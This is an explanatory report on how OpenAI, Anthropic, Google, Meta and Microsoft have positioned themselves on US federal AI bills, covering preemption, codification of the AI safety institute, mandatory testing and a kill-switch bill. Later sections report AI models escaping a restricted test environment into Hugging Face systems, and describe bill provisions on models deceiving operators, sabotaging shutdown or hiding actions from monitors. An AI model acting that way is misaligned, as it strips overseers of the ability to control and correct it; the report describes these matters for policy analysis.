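# Frontier AI developers' public positions on specific US federal AI bills

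## What counts as a company position on a federal bill

Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed dozens of bills on artificial intelligence (AI). Some would give a federal testing body a statutory basis or require developers of the most capable models to undergo outside audits. Others would override state AI laws or address a narrow problem such as deepfakes or AI chip exports. Developers have commented publicly on many of these bills, often in language vague enough to fit several at once. The value of a statement of support depends on exactly what the company supported and whether it would still support it after an AI disaster, when Congress might want something much stricter.

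The five companies that matter most are all frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and its underlying GPT models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google develops its Gemini models through its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models and has released many of them for anyone to download. Microsoft sells AI through its cloud and office software, is a large investor in OpenAI, and trains its own models. Several bills define frontier developers by the amount of computing used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

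Companies also speak through trade associations, which have mostly preferred one national AI rule to many state ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents internet and communications firms, including Google and Meta. TechNet is a network of technology executives that lobbies in Washington and in state capitals. BSA, the Software Alliance, represents makers of business software such as Microsoft. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has a broader membership that includes hardware makers. NetChoice also lobbies, but people outside Washington know it mainly for suing states over their internet laws.

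### From draft to law

Members of Congress often release a discussion draft of a complicated bill before introducing it, so that companies and advocates can object while the text is still easy to change. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) pointed out that the two representatives had not formally introduced it. A discussion draft has no bill number or committee, and nobody can vote on it. On July 23, the same members introduced a reworked version of the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

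Bills are easy to introduce, but whether most of them advance depends on a committee chair. The House or Senate refers each new bill to one or more committees, which receive far more bills than they can consider, so the chair chooses which to take up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the committee may hold a hearing on a chosen bill, where invited witnesses speak briefly, submit longer written testimony and answer questions. It then holds a markup, a meeting at which members propose and vote on amendments before deciding whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely schedule a markup unless they expect a majority for the bill. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed referral to two House committees as the latest action on the FRONTIER Act.

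The House can pass a bill with two-thirds of those voting, under a fast procedure that allows no amendments, or with a simple majority, under terms that the majority party's leaders largely control. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where members can keep debating most bills indefinitely. Ending the debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a bill generally needs support from both parties. An endorsement means less when a bill has no chance of getting 60 votes, because the company gives up very little by backing it. Senate rules also mostly allow amendments on unrelated subjects, so a clause on AI can be part of a large bill about something else, and a company may have a position on the clause but none on the rest of the bill.

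Both chambers must then pass identical text. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which rarely happens.

Very few AI bills have become law. In the August 2026 version of the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected AI bills, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 had done so. That act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, had passed the Senate. The KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that includes rules for chatbots, had passed the House. Most of the other bills were listed as "Introduced".

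All of these pending bills have the same deadline. A Congress lasts two years, and under the Twentieth Amendment members' terms end on January 3 of odd-numbered years. A bill that has not become law by then expires, as the Library of Congress' *Tip of the Congressional Iceberg Redux* (2020) explains. Bills survive the break between the two yearly sessions because committees resume their business where they left it, under a rule printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. At the end of the second year, however, even bills that have cleared committee are dead unless someone reintroduces them, as Senator Bingaman's office told constituents in *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed by the end of this year?* (2010).

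All the bills mentioned so far are from the 119th Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. A sponsor would have to reintroduce any bill still pending then in the 120th Congress, under a new number and quite possibly with different text, and the DEFIANCE Act would need a new Senate vote. A company that endorsed the old bill has not committed to supporting the new one. It can repeat its endorsement, attach conditions or say nothing without contradicting its earlier position.

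### What happens to state laws

Much of the argument over federal AI bills concerns preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law on the same matter. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) describes the two ways it can displace state law. Congress can write a clause that does so expressly, or a court can find that Congress meant to do so implicitly, for instance because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. A federal bill with no preemption clause may therefore still override some state laws. Congress can guard against this with a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law it wants to preserve.

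The scope of a preemption clause matters as much as whether a bill has one. In floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum standard that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states adopt tougher pollution standards than the federal one. Ceiling preemption also bars states from going further than the federal rule.

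Suppose a state requires AI developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, and Congress then passes a law that allows them 15 days. If the federal law is a floor, the state's stricter rule stays in force, and developers covered by it still have 72 hours. If the federal law is a ceiling, it overrides the state's rule and developers have 15 days. A state rule that allowed 30 days would be overridden in either case. The deadlines in this example come from the June discussion draft, which gave developers 15 days to report, and the FRONTIER Act, which gave them 72 hours (Parshall, 2026, *Congress moves at tech pace*).

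A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and it need not set any federal rules in their place. Bills that do contain federal rules can also have time limits. The June draft, for example, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years.

Two companies can both ask for "a federal standard" when one wants a federal minimum that leaves state laws in place and the other wants federal law to override them. Supporters of broad preemption, in AI as in other industries, point to the cost of obeying many different laws and to the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can try out policies and are closer to their voters, and that state courts compensate people whom federal rules overlook. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause.

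### Where companies put their positions on record

The best evidence is a dated post on a company's own site that names the bill and says whether the company wants it to pass, because it leaves no doubt about who is speaking or which text they mean. Written testimony is nearly as good, but committees often hold hearings on an issue rather than a bill, so a witness can discuss AI safety at length without taking a side on any legislation. During spoken testimony, committee members can press for a yes or no and occasionally get an answer the company would not have chosen to publish, though the company can more easily walk back an answer given on the spot.

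A company's signature on an open letter shows that it found the text acceptable. Because all the signatories had to agree on the wording, the company may have preferred a stronger or weaker letter.

Sponsors publish endorsements to build momentum for a bill and choose quotations for that purpose, so a release may leave out a supporter's objections. When the advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan's office called its support critical to broadening the coalition behind the bill, in a release archived by Capitol Releases. *What They're Saying*, which her office put out within a week of the bill's introduction, quotes Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praising the speed of the drafting and the "new teeth" in the text. Those lines come from the post cited above, where Parshall also complained that the bill had dropped the June draft's protections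 for whistleblowers, and that the ban on state laws would remain if a court struck down the federal duties. The release omits both complaints. It does include some other supporters' reservations. For example, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked that state laws stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

The same release quotes none of the five companies or their associations. This does not show that they opposed the bill. They may have declined to give a quotation, still been reading the text, or never been asked. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, includes no outside supporters, only members of Congress.

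A trade association's statement establishes the association's position, not that of each member. Members may disagree among themselves, and a company that does not want to be seen opposing a popular bill can let the association oppose it instead. News reports blur this distinction further. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing the industry opposed the June draft, but that report alone does not show where Google or Anthropic stood.

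A lobbying disclosure can show that a company paid people to work on a bill such as H.R. 9925, but not what position they took on it. Federal law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports listing their income or expenses, the names of the lobbyists involved, and the specific issues they worked on, including bill numbers. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, checks a sample of these reports by asking for the supporting paperwork. City Ethics quotes an interpretation of the law under which a bill number alone is not full disclosure, since a long bill has many provisions and the client may care about only one or two. The form also has no field for whether the client wanted the bill passed, amended or defeated.

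Reports from unnamed sources sometimes describe what companies ask for in private. Companies can deny these reports more easily than any other evidence, and the source may want to make the company look helpful or obstructive. Such a report should not count as the company's position by itself, but it is a reason to look for a public statement that confirms or contradicts it.

### Support for regulation and support for a bill

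Sorting the statements takes five categories:

- An endorsement is a public statement by a company that it wants a named bill passed.
- Qualified support is public support for parts of a named bill, or for the bill on condition that Congress changes it.
- A general call for legislation asks Congress to act and names no bill.
- Opposition is a public statement that a named bill should not pass, or that Congress should take a named provision out of it.
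- "No public position found" means that a search of the company's site, hearing records, letters and news turned up nothing on that bill. It does not mean that the company is neutral.

Companies and journalists most easily confuse the third category with the first. A company might tell Congress that it supports "a national framework for frontier AI". In June 2026, that description fitted the Great American AI Act, which included three-year preemption and whistleblower protections. By the end of July, it fitted the FRONTIER Act equally well, although the whistleblower protections had been removed and a new section let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sincerely want a national framework and still strongly oppose that section, so unless it names the bill, its position on the suspension power remains unclear.

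Naming a bill does not always make a company's position on it clear. On September 15, 2026, CBS News ran a story headlined *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), but the first sentence said that OpenAI supported "parts of" the FRONTIER Act. That is qualified support, which someone who read only the headline could easily have recorded as an endorsement.

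## Bills to put the AI safety institute into law

In October 2024, all five companies asked Congress to pass a law giving the U.S. AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. The Biden administration had created the institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. No statute established the institute, so a later administration could rename it, give it different work or close it.

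Codifying a body such as the AI safety institute means writing it into a statute. The statute can set the body's name, duties and funding limit, which only another act of Congress can then change. Codification does not guarantee funding, because Congress authorizes spending in one law and appropriates it in another, usually a year at a time. Congress can also fund an office that has no statute. It appropriated up to $10 million for the institute's successor for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

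### The bills of 2024

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) in April 2024 with two colleagues. Under their bill, the institute would have developed benchmarks, evaluations and documentation standards for AI systems, and worked with companies on voluntary guidelines. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, the bill also included prize competitions, public datasets, an alliance with other countries on standards, and testbeds where companies could evaluate their systems with help from the national laboratories. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) puts the standards and testing provisions under a heading that begins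 with "voluntary".

The House bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497), was narrower. Its lead sponsors were Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the Great American AI Act draft, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would have set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST. The center could have evaluated what AI systems can and cannot do and researched better ways to test them, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system under controlled conditions to find its flaws. A consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups would have supported the center. The bill would have authorized $10 million for fiscal 2025 and ended the center after six years.

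H.R. 9497 would have kept testing voluntary, so a developer could have refused every test without penalty. The bill gave no agency new regulatory authority and prohibited forcing private companies to share data. It also barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from using information a company shared with NIST under the bill to regulate that company. The drawback is that if the center had learned of a dangerous capability this way, regulators would have needed to establish it from another source before acting.

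### Who signed and who endorsed

On July 29, 2024, more than 45 companies and organizations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce and House Science committees asking them to authorize the AI safety institute. The letter named no bill, although the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* described it as "urging passage" of the Cantwell-Young bill. The Senate committee approved that bill on July 31.

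The October letter (ITI and ARI, 2024) was more specific. Its 66 signatories, headed by ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They wrote to the leaders of both chambers on October 21, named both bills and asked for a law before the Congress ended. They wanted the two chambers to agree on "final legislation" that would codify the institute and fund it to research and test AI systems, including before deployment. They did not ask Congress to pass either bill as written, and they did not mention the Senate bill's prizes or datasets. The letter is therefore best read as qualified support for both bills.

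The House bill has the clearest endorsements. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as endorsers, though this is the committee's account, not the companies' own statements.

| Company | July 2024 letter | October 2024 letter | Committee's list of endorsers for H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Listed |
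| Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed | Listed |
| Google | Did not sign | Signed | Listed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Not listed |

The trade associations supported the bills at least as strongly. TechNet announced its support for both, and ITI appears on the House committee's list. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) endorsed the Senate bill after the committee vote. In a November 21 letter published by SIIA (2024), supporters urged congressional leaders to act on AI in the last two months of the Congress. Both bills expired in January 2025 without becoming law.

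### The institute becomes CAISI

Five months later, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated June 3, the new administration announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that codification might have prevented. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and CIO Dive reported that he added, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and would also look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

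The change was smaller than Lutnick's language suggested. CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month. ARI, which had helped lead the 2024 letters, welcomed the change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it as continuing the institute's core mission.

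CAISI's troubles in 2026 were more serious. In April the administration removed CAISI's new head, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Khanna (2026) also asked about reports that CAISI had taken down documentation on its testing agreements with companies and had been blocked from publishing assessments of models. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took charge temporarily. A Commerce official said the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

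The House bills of 2024 and 2026 would protect the center's existence much better than its independence. The 2024 bill would have fixed the center's name, and closing the center would have taken an act of Congress. But most of the activities in that bill were things the center "may" do, so an administration could still have dropped some and concentrated on others. The 2026 bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to appoint a qualified director within three months. It would not protect that director from being dismissed soon after the appointment, and it leaves the publication of evaluations to the director's discretion.

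### The proposals of 2026

Young and Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on February 26, 2026, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office. The new version would authorize CAISI, whose role would still be to develop voluntary standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global* quotes TechNet, BSA, SIIA and several policy groups in support, but none of the five companies. In it, SIIA's Paul Lekas complained that Britain's equivalent institute had ten times the staff and funding.

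Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in the House on June 18. It would rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee voted on the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let developers sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations of risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The substitute would give the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority and would restore the 2024 bar on using a company's information to regulate it. The center would expire after five years. Another bill, H.R. 8516, would establish CAISI under its existing name.

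The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by a vote of 29 to 0. Members added work on standards for AI agents and an assessment of trends in AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, which Obernolte called "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. Roll Call reported that he proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, expecting a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts.

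The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists only two endorsers, ITI and the policy group SeedAI. This list and the Senate release may mean that the companies have lost interest since 2024, or that they have left it to their associations to endorse the bills.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) took codification further. Section 102 would have put CAISI into law for three years and authorized $100 million a year. CAISI could also have charged fees to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It would have licensed the outside auditors that the draft required those developers to use, read the auditors' reports, and referred possible violations to the Attorney General. CAISI's own guidelines would have remained voluntary, but its director would have helped enforce mandatory rules. Cybersecurity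 Dive reported that the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would also codify CAISI and have it certify auditors.

In a statement, TechNet welcomed discussion of national rules but did not ask Congress to pass the draft. Its president, Linda Moore, said the framework "should help advance the long-overdue conversation in Congress" and did not single out CAISI.

### Why the companies wanted it

The bills may have drawn support in 2024 because they imposed no requirements on the companies. This would explain why the October letter's signatories ranged from Lockheed Martin and the National Retail Federation to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which focuses on catastrophic risk. They would have disagreed over almost any binding rules, but could all support an office that had no power to make them. TechNet was less enthusiastic in 2026, when the draft combined codification with audits and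 fees. That also fits this explanation, although the draft covered much else and Moore's caution may have had little to do with CAISI.

The bills' harmlessness explains only why companies did not object. Companies do not sign letters supporting every harmless bill, so they must have expected to gain something from these.

Putting the institute into law would help preserve a testing partner that some developers already had. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* reports that by late 2024 the institute was testing major models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, under voluntary agreements, and that a national security memorandum had made it the government's main contact for such work. Federal testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a company cannot easily get. A developer that planned to keep working with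 them had reason to want the office to survive a change of president. OpenAI and Anthropic both appear on the endorsement list for H.R. 9497, which may reflect this interest, though Google is on the list too.

There was also a commercial argument, which applied even to companies that trained no frontier models. The July signatories argued that many businesses were holding back from AI because they worried about the risks, and that trusted standards would encourage them to adopt it. In October the signatories warned that without a strong American institute, other countries might write the rules. Voluntary standards that AI companies helped to draft would suit those companies better than slow adoption or rules written abroad.

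Both explanations apply, since the benefits were real and the protections in the bills let companies receive them with almost no burden. The companies did accept the risk that Congress could later make the voluntary tests compulsory, and the 2026 draft showed how quickly an office without regulatory power could acquire a role in enforcement. Still, no company had to give anything up in 2024, so its signature is poor evidence of how it would treat a bill for mandatory testing.

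### Why it did not pass

Congress had little time to pass these bills in 2024. The House committee approved H.R. 9497 on September 11, less than two months before a presidential election. The Congressional Budget Office sent Congress its cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), on December 18. The House and Senate, which had different bills, then had 16 days, including Christmas, to agree on one text and pass it before that Congress ended.

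The institute was already running and would keep running if Congress did nothing, so members also faced no immediate loss from postponing the bill. Broad support does not help a bill much when no supporter is prepared to press members hard over the outcome, and there is little sign that any of the 66 signatories was.

The word "safety" may also have been an obstacle. The House sponsors left it out of their center's name in 2024, when the institute still used it, and Lutnick's remarks the following year show that the new administration readily associated the institute with regulation and censorship. If the word was the problem, the administration's renaming of the institute as CAISI should have helped. The unanimous vote on H.R. 9363 suggests that Republicans on the committee did not object to the office itself, but in August 2026 Steptoe still listed no codification bill among enacted laws.

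By then, codification had become tied to the much harder fight over preemption. Obernolte was promoting a separate CAISI bill while also including CAISI in a package that would override state AI laws. A popular provision can win votes for such a package, but members who want it then have less reason to pass it separately, and if the package fails over preemption, codification fails with it. Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also released a broader proposal of her own, a comprehensive framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

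## Bills for licences, mandatory evaluations and shutdown capability

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. His suggestion was much stronger than the voluntary testing office in the following year's codification bills. A developer that needs a license has to satisfy the government before it can go ahead, while those bills would have let it decline every test.

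Altman made the proposal in his opening statement, without prompting from senators. He went further when questioned by Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican. According to the U.S. Senate's record of the hearing, Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and asked whether AI tools should need licenses too. "Yes," Altman said. "We've been calling for this." He agreed that a new agency should issue the licenses and be able to revoke them, even if that put a company out of business. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted existing regulators to oversee rules for particular uses of AI instead of creating a new agency, and said only that some tools might "potentially" need a license.

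In his answers, Altman called for legislation in general and did not comment on any bill. He also did not say where the threshold would lie or what a model would have to do to pass.

That September Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a short framework for AI legislation. It proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, praised the framework at a hearing a few days later and supported licensing for advanced models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a testing and auditing regime when he testified in July, but that was before the framework existed, so his testimony is not a position on it. Smith's support counts for less than an endorsement of a bill would, because an outline leaves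 out the thresholds, deadlines and penalties that companies usually fight over.

### Altman's testimony in 2025

Altman and Smith testified again on May 8, 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, strongly opposed European-style AI rules. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reported that the witnesses wanted minimal regulation and maximum government support. In his opening statement, published by the Senate, Smith asked for faster permitting, more investment in skills and the right approach to export controls, but did not mention licenses.

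Altman's best-known answer that day was that government approval before release would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, summarized it as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before releasing them. But the question was narrower, and its wording described a process few witnesses would defend. In Coconote's automatic transcript, the questioner asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process".

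Still, a license to release a model is a form of prior approval, and Altman had proposed one in 2023. His two answers are consistent only if he objected to heavy-handed approval rather than to approval itself, a distinction he did not make. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, concluded that Altman had switched positions.

Another answer from the same hearing is better evidence of a change. When a senator asked about leaving AI standards to NIST, Altman said this could help but he did not think it was necessary. NIST standards are not heavy-handed, and less than a year earlier OpenAI had signed two letters asking Congress to authorize an institute at NIST that would work on them. Lima-Strong also reported that Altman later called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which is too vague to show which bills, if any, he would support.

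Between 2023 and 2025, the politics changed at least as much as Altman's position did. Safety was a priority for many policymakers in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but by 2025 the federal government worried more about overregulation. If OpenAI's position followed the politics, it could change again when they do, and the 2025 testimony would be a poor guide to what the company would accept after a disaster. There are already signs of change. In September 2026 Altman called the administration's voluntary review of a forthcoming OpenAI model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI also asked for mandatory rules that month.

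### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal turned from licenses to compulsory testing when they introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025).

The bill covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A company falls under the bill as soon as it takes steps to start a training run. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The department therefore could not widen its own reach, and a dangerous model trained with less computing would stay outside the bill until Congress acted.

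S. 2938 would require each covered developer to take part in a testing program and give the department the information it requested. That could include the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers set during training, which are enough to run a copy of the system). These are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Unlike the House codification bills, S. 2938 does not bar regulators from using what a company shares with the testers, and one of the program's stated purposes is to inform regulation.

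The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up the program. Its testers would try to bypass a model's safeguards as skillfully as a sophisticated attacker. They would collect data on how likely the model is to escape its operators' control, deceive them, help a foreign adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. They would also assess the risk of a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets, which seems hard to test for before release. The developer would receive a formal report on the results.

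A developer that refused could not deploy its system, including by releasing the weights for anyone to download. It would also be fined at least $1 million a day for refusing, even if it kept the model in-house.

The bill requires testing but not approval, although Reason (2025) described it as sending models to the Energy Department for "testing and approval". It sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to block a model because of a bad result, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly. But the bill also sets no deadline for the tests, and it does not say whether taking part means waiting for them to finish. If the department decided that developers had to wait, it could delay a release for months, and a developer that went ahead anyway would risk a penalty of $1 million a day if its own reading of the requirement was wrong.

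Under S. 2938, Congress would receive a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and yearly updates until the program expired after seven years. The plan would have to summarize the test results, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements. Separately, the program would develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". For a developer, the testing could matter less than these proposals, because backing the bill would mean helping to build the case for licensing, and possibly for the government taking over the company.

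Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill, according to MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. Two web searches for reactions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NetChoice, TechNet and CCIA found no position from any of them. The searches did not cover Microsoft, BSA or ITI. They also did not cover the companies' own sites, letters or lobbying reports, where a statement could still exist.

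Anthropic has come closest to supporting the central idea of S. 2938. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* cited remarks by Amodei in favor of accountability before release, but noted that they did not endorse the bill. In July 2026 Amodei supported mandatory safety testing for all "sufficiently capable" models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but he again named no bill. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would let a court block a model, is better evidence of what the company would accept.

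### Three bills from 2026

Three narrower bills followed in 2026. In March, Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) on July 21. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917).

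| Bill | Models covered | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 | General-purpose models with dangerous capabilities, over 10 million monthly users or downloads, or over 10^26 training operations | Publish information on training data, risks, test results and computing power | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as for unfair or deceptive practices |
| S. 5061 | Models good at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health | Give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model 21 days before release; register it with NIST | Attorney General; at least $100,000 a day for withholding access |
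| H.R. 9917 | Models that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Keep the ability to shut the model down; report incidents within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security; up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |

H.R. 8094 would require the least of the large developers. The FTC would write the detailed rules, but a company could satisfy some or all of them by putting the required information in a system card or model card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model. It could also redact anything that would endanger security. Fully open-source models are exempt, though the bill does not define the term. The lack of a definition matters to Meta in particular, because a developer can release a model's weights while keeping its training data secret. The sponsors' list of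 endorsers, as reposted by Capitol Releases, includes no AI companies, only Americans for Responsible Innovation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Mental Health America.

Warner's bill, S. 5061, would require developers to give the government access to models before release, which they now do voluntarily. A June 2026 executive order invited them to provide access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", as Lau and colleagues reported. Under the bill, the NSA would get a model's weights and everything else it needed to run the model. It could then advise the developer on security, but the developer could ignore the advice. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* pointed out that the bill requires neither government approval nor any mitigations.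 A provider that released a model without giving access would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before the Attorney General could act.

S. 5061 has no computing threshold. A new board at NIST would determine which capabilities make a model dangerous enough for the bill to cover, and its members would include technical experts from AI companies. A developer could also contest whether it had to register a model. Companies would therefore have some influence over the bill's scope even after it became law, which gives them a reason to prefer it to S. 2938.

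H.R. 9917 is the only one of the three bills that would let an official switch a model off. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The July 13 draft is narrower, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order only after finding that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct nobody intended. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary did not reply within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

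The bill got much of its publicity from an incident in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a restricted environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) noted that the draft predated the public disclosure, so the sponsors did not write it in response. The bill might not cover the incident, because the draft excludes anything that happens during red teaming "or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being evaluated at the time. The department could argue that the testing stopped being controlled once the models reached the internet. A developer that wanted to improve the bill could start by asking the sponsors to clarify whether the exclusion applies when models escape a test.

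None of these three bills would require the government to approve a model before release. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, would pressure Congress to require such approval. According to Steptoe's summary, the bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed a law that required federal officials to review and approve AI products and included several other protections.

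The sponsors' pages and news coverage reviewed for H.R. 8094, S. 5061 and H.R. 9917 contain no endorsement or opposition from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or the five trade associations. This evidence is weaker than that for S. 2938 because it does not include a search for each company by name. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on H.R. 9917, according to a news story that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted as *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*.

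### Why companies stay silent

A company may say nothing about a bill because it expects the bill to die, because it opposes the bill but does not want anyone to notice, or because it is negotiating with the sponsors in private. These explanations lead to different predictions about what the company would do if a disaster gave the bill a real chance of passing.

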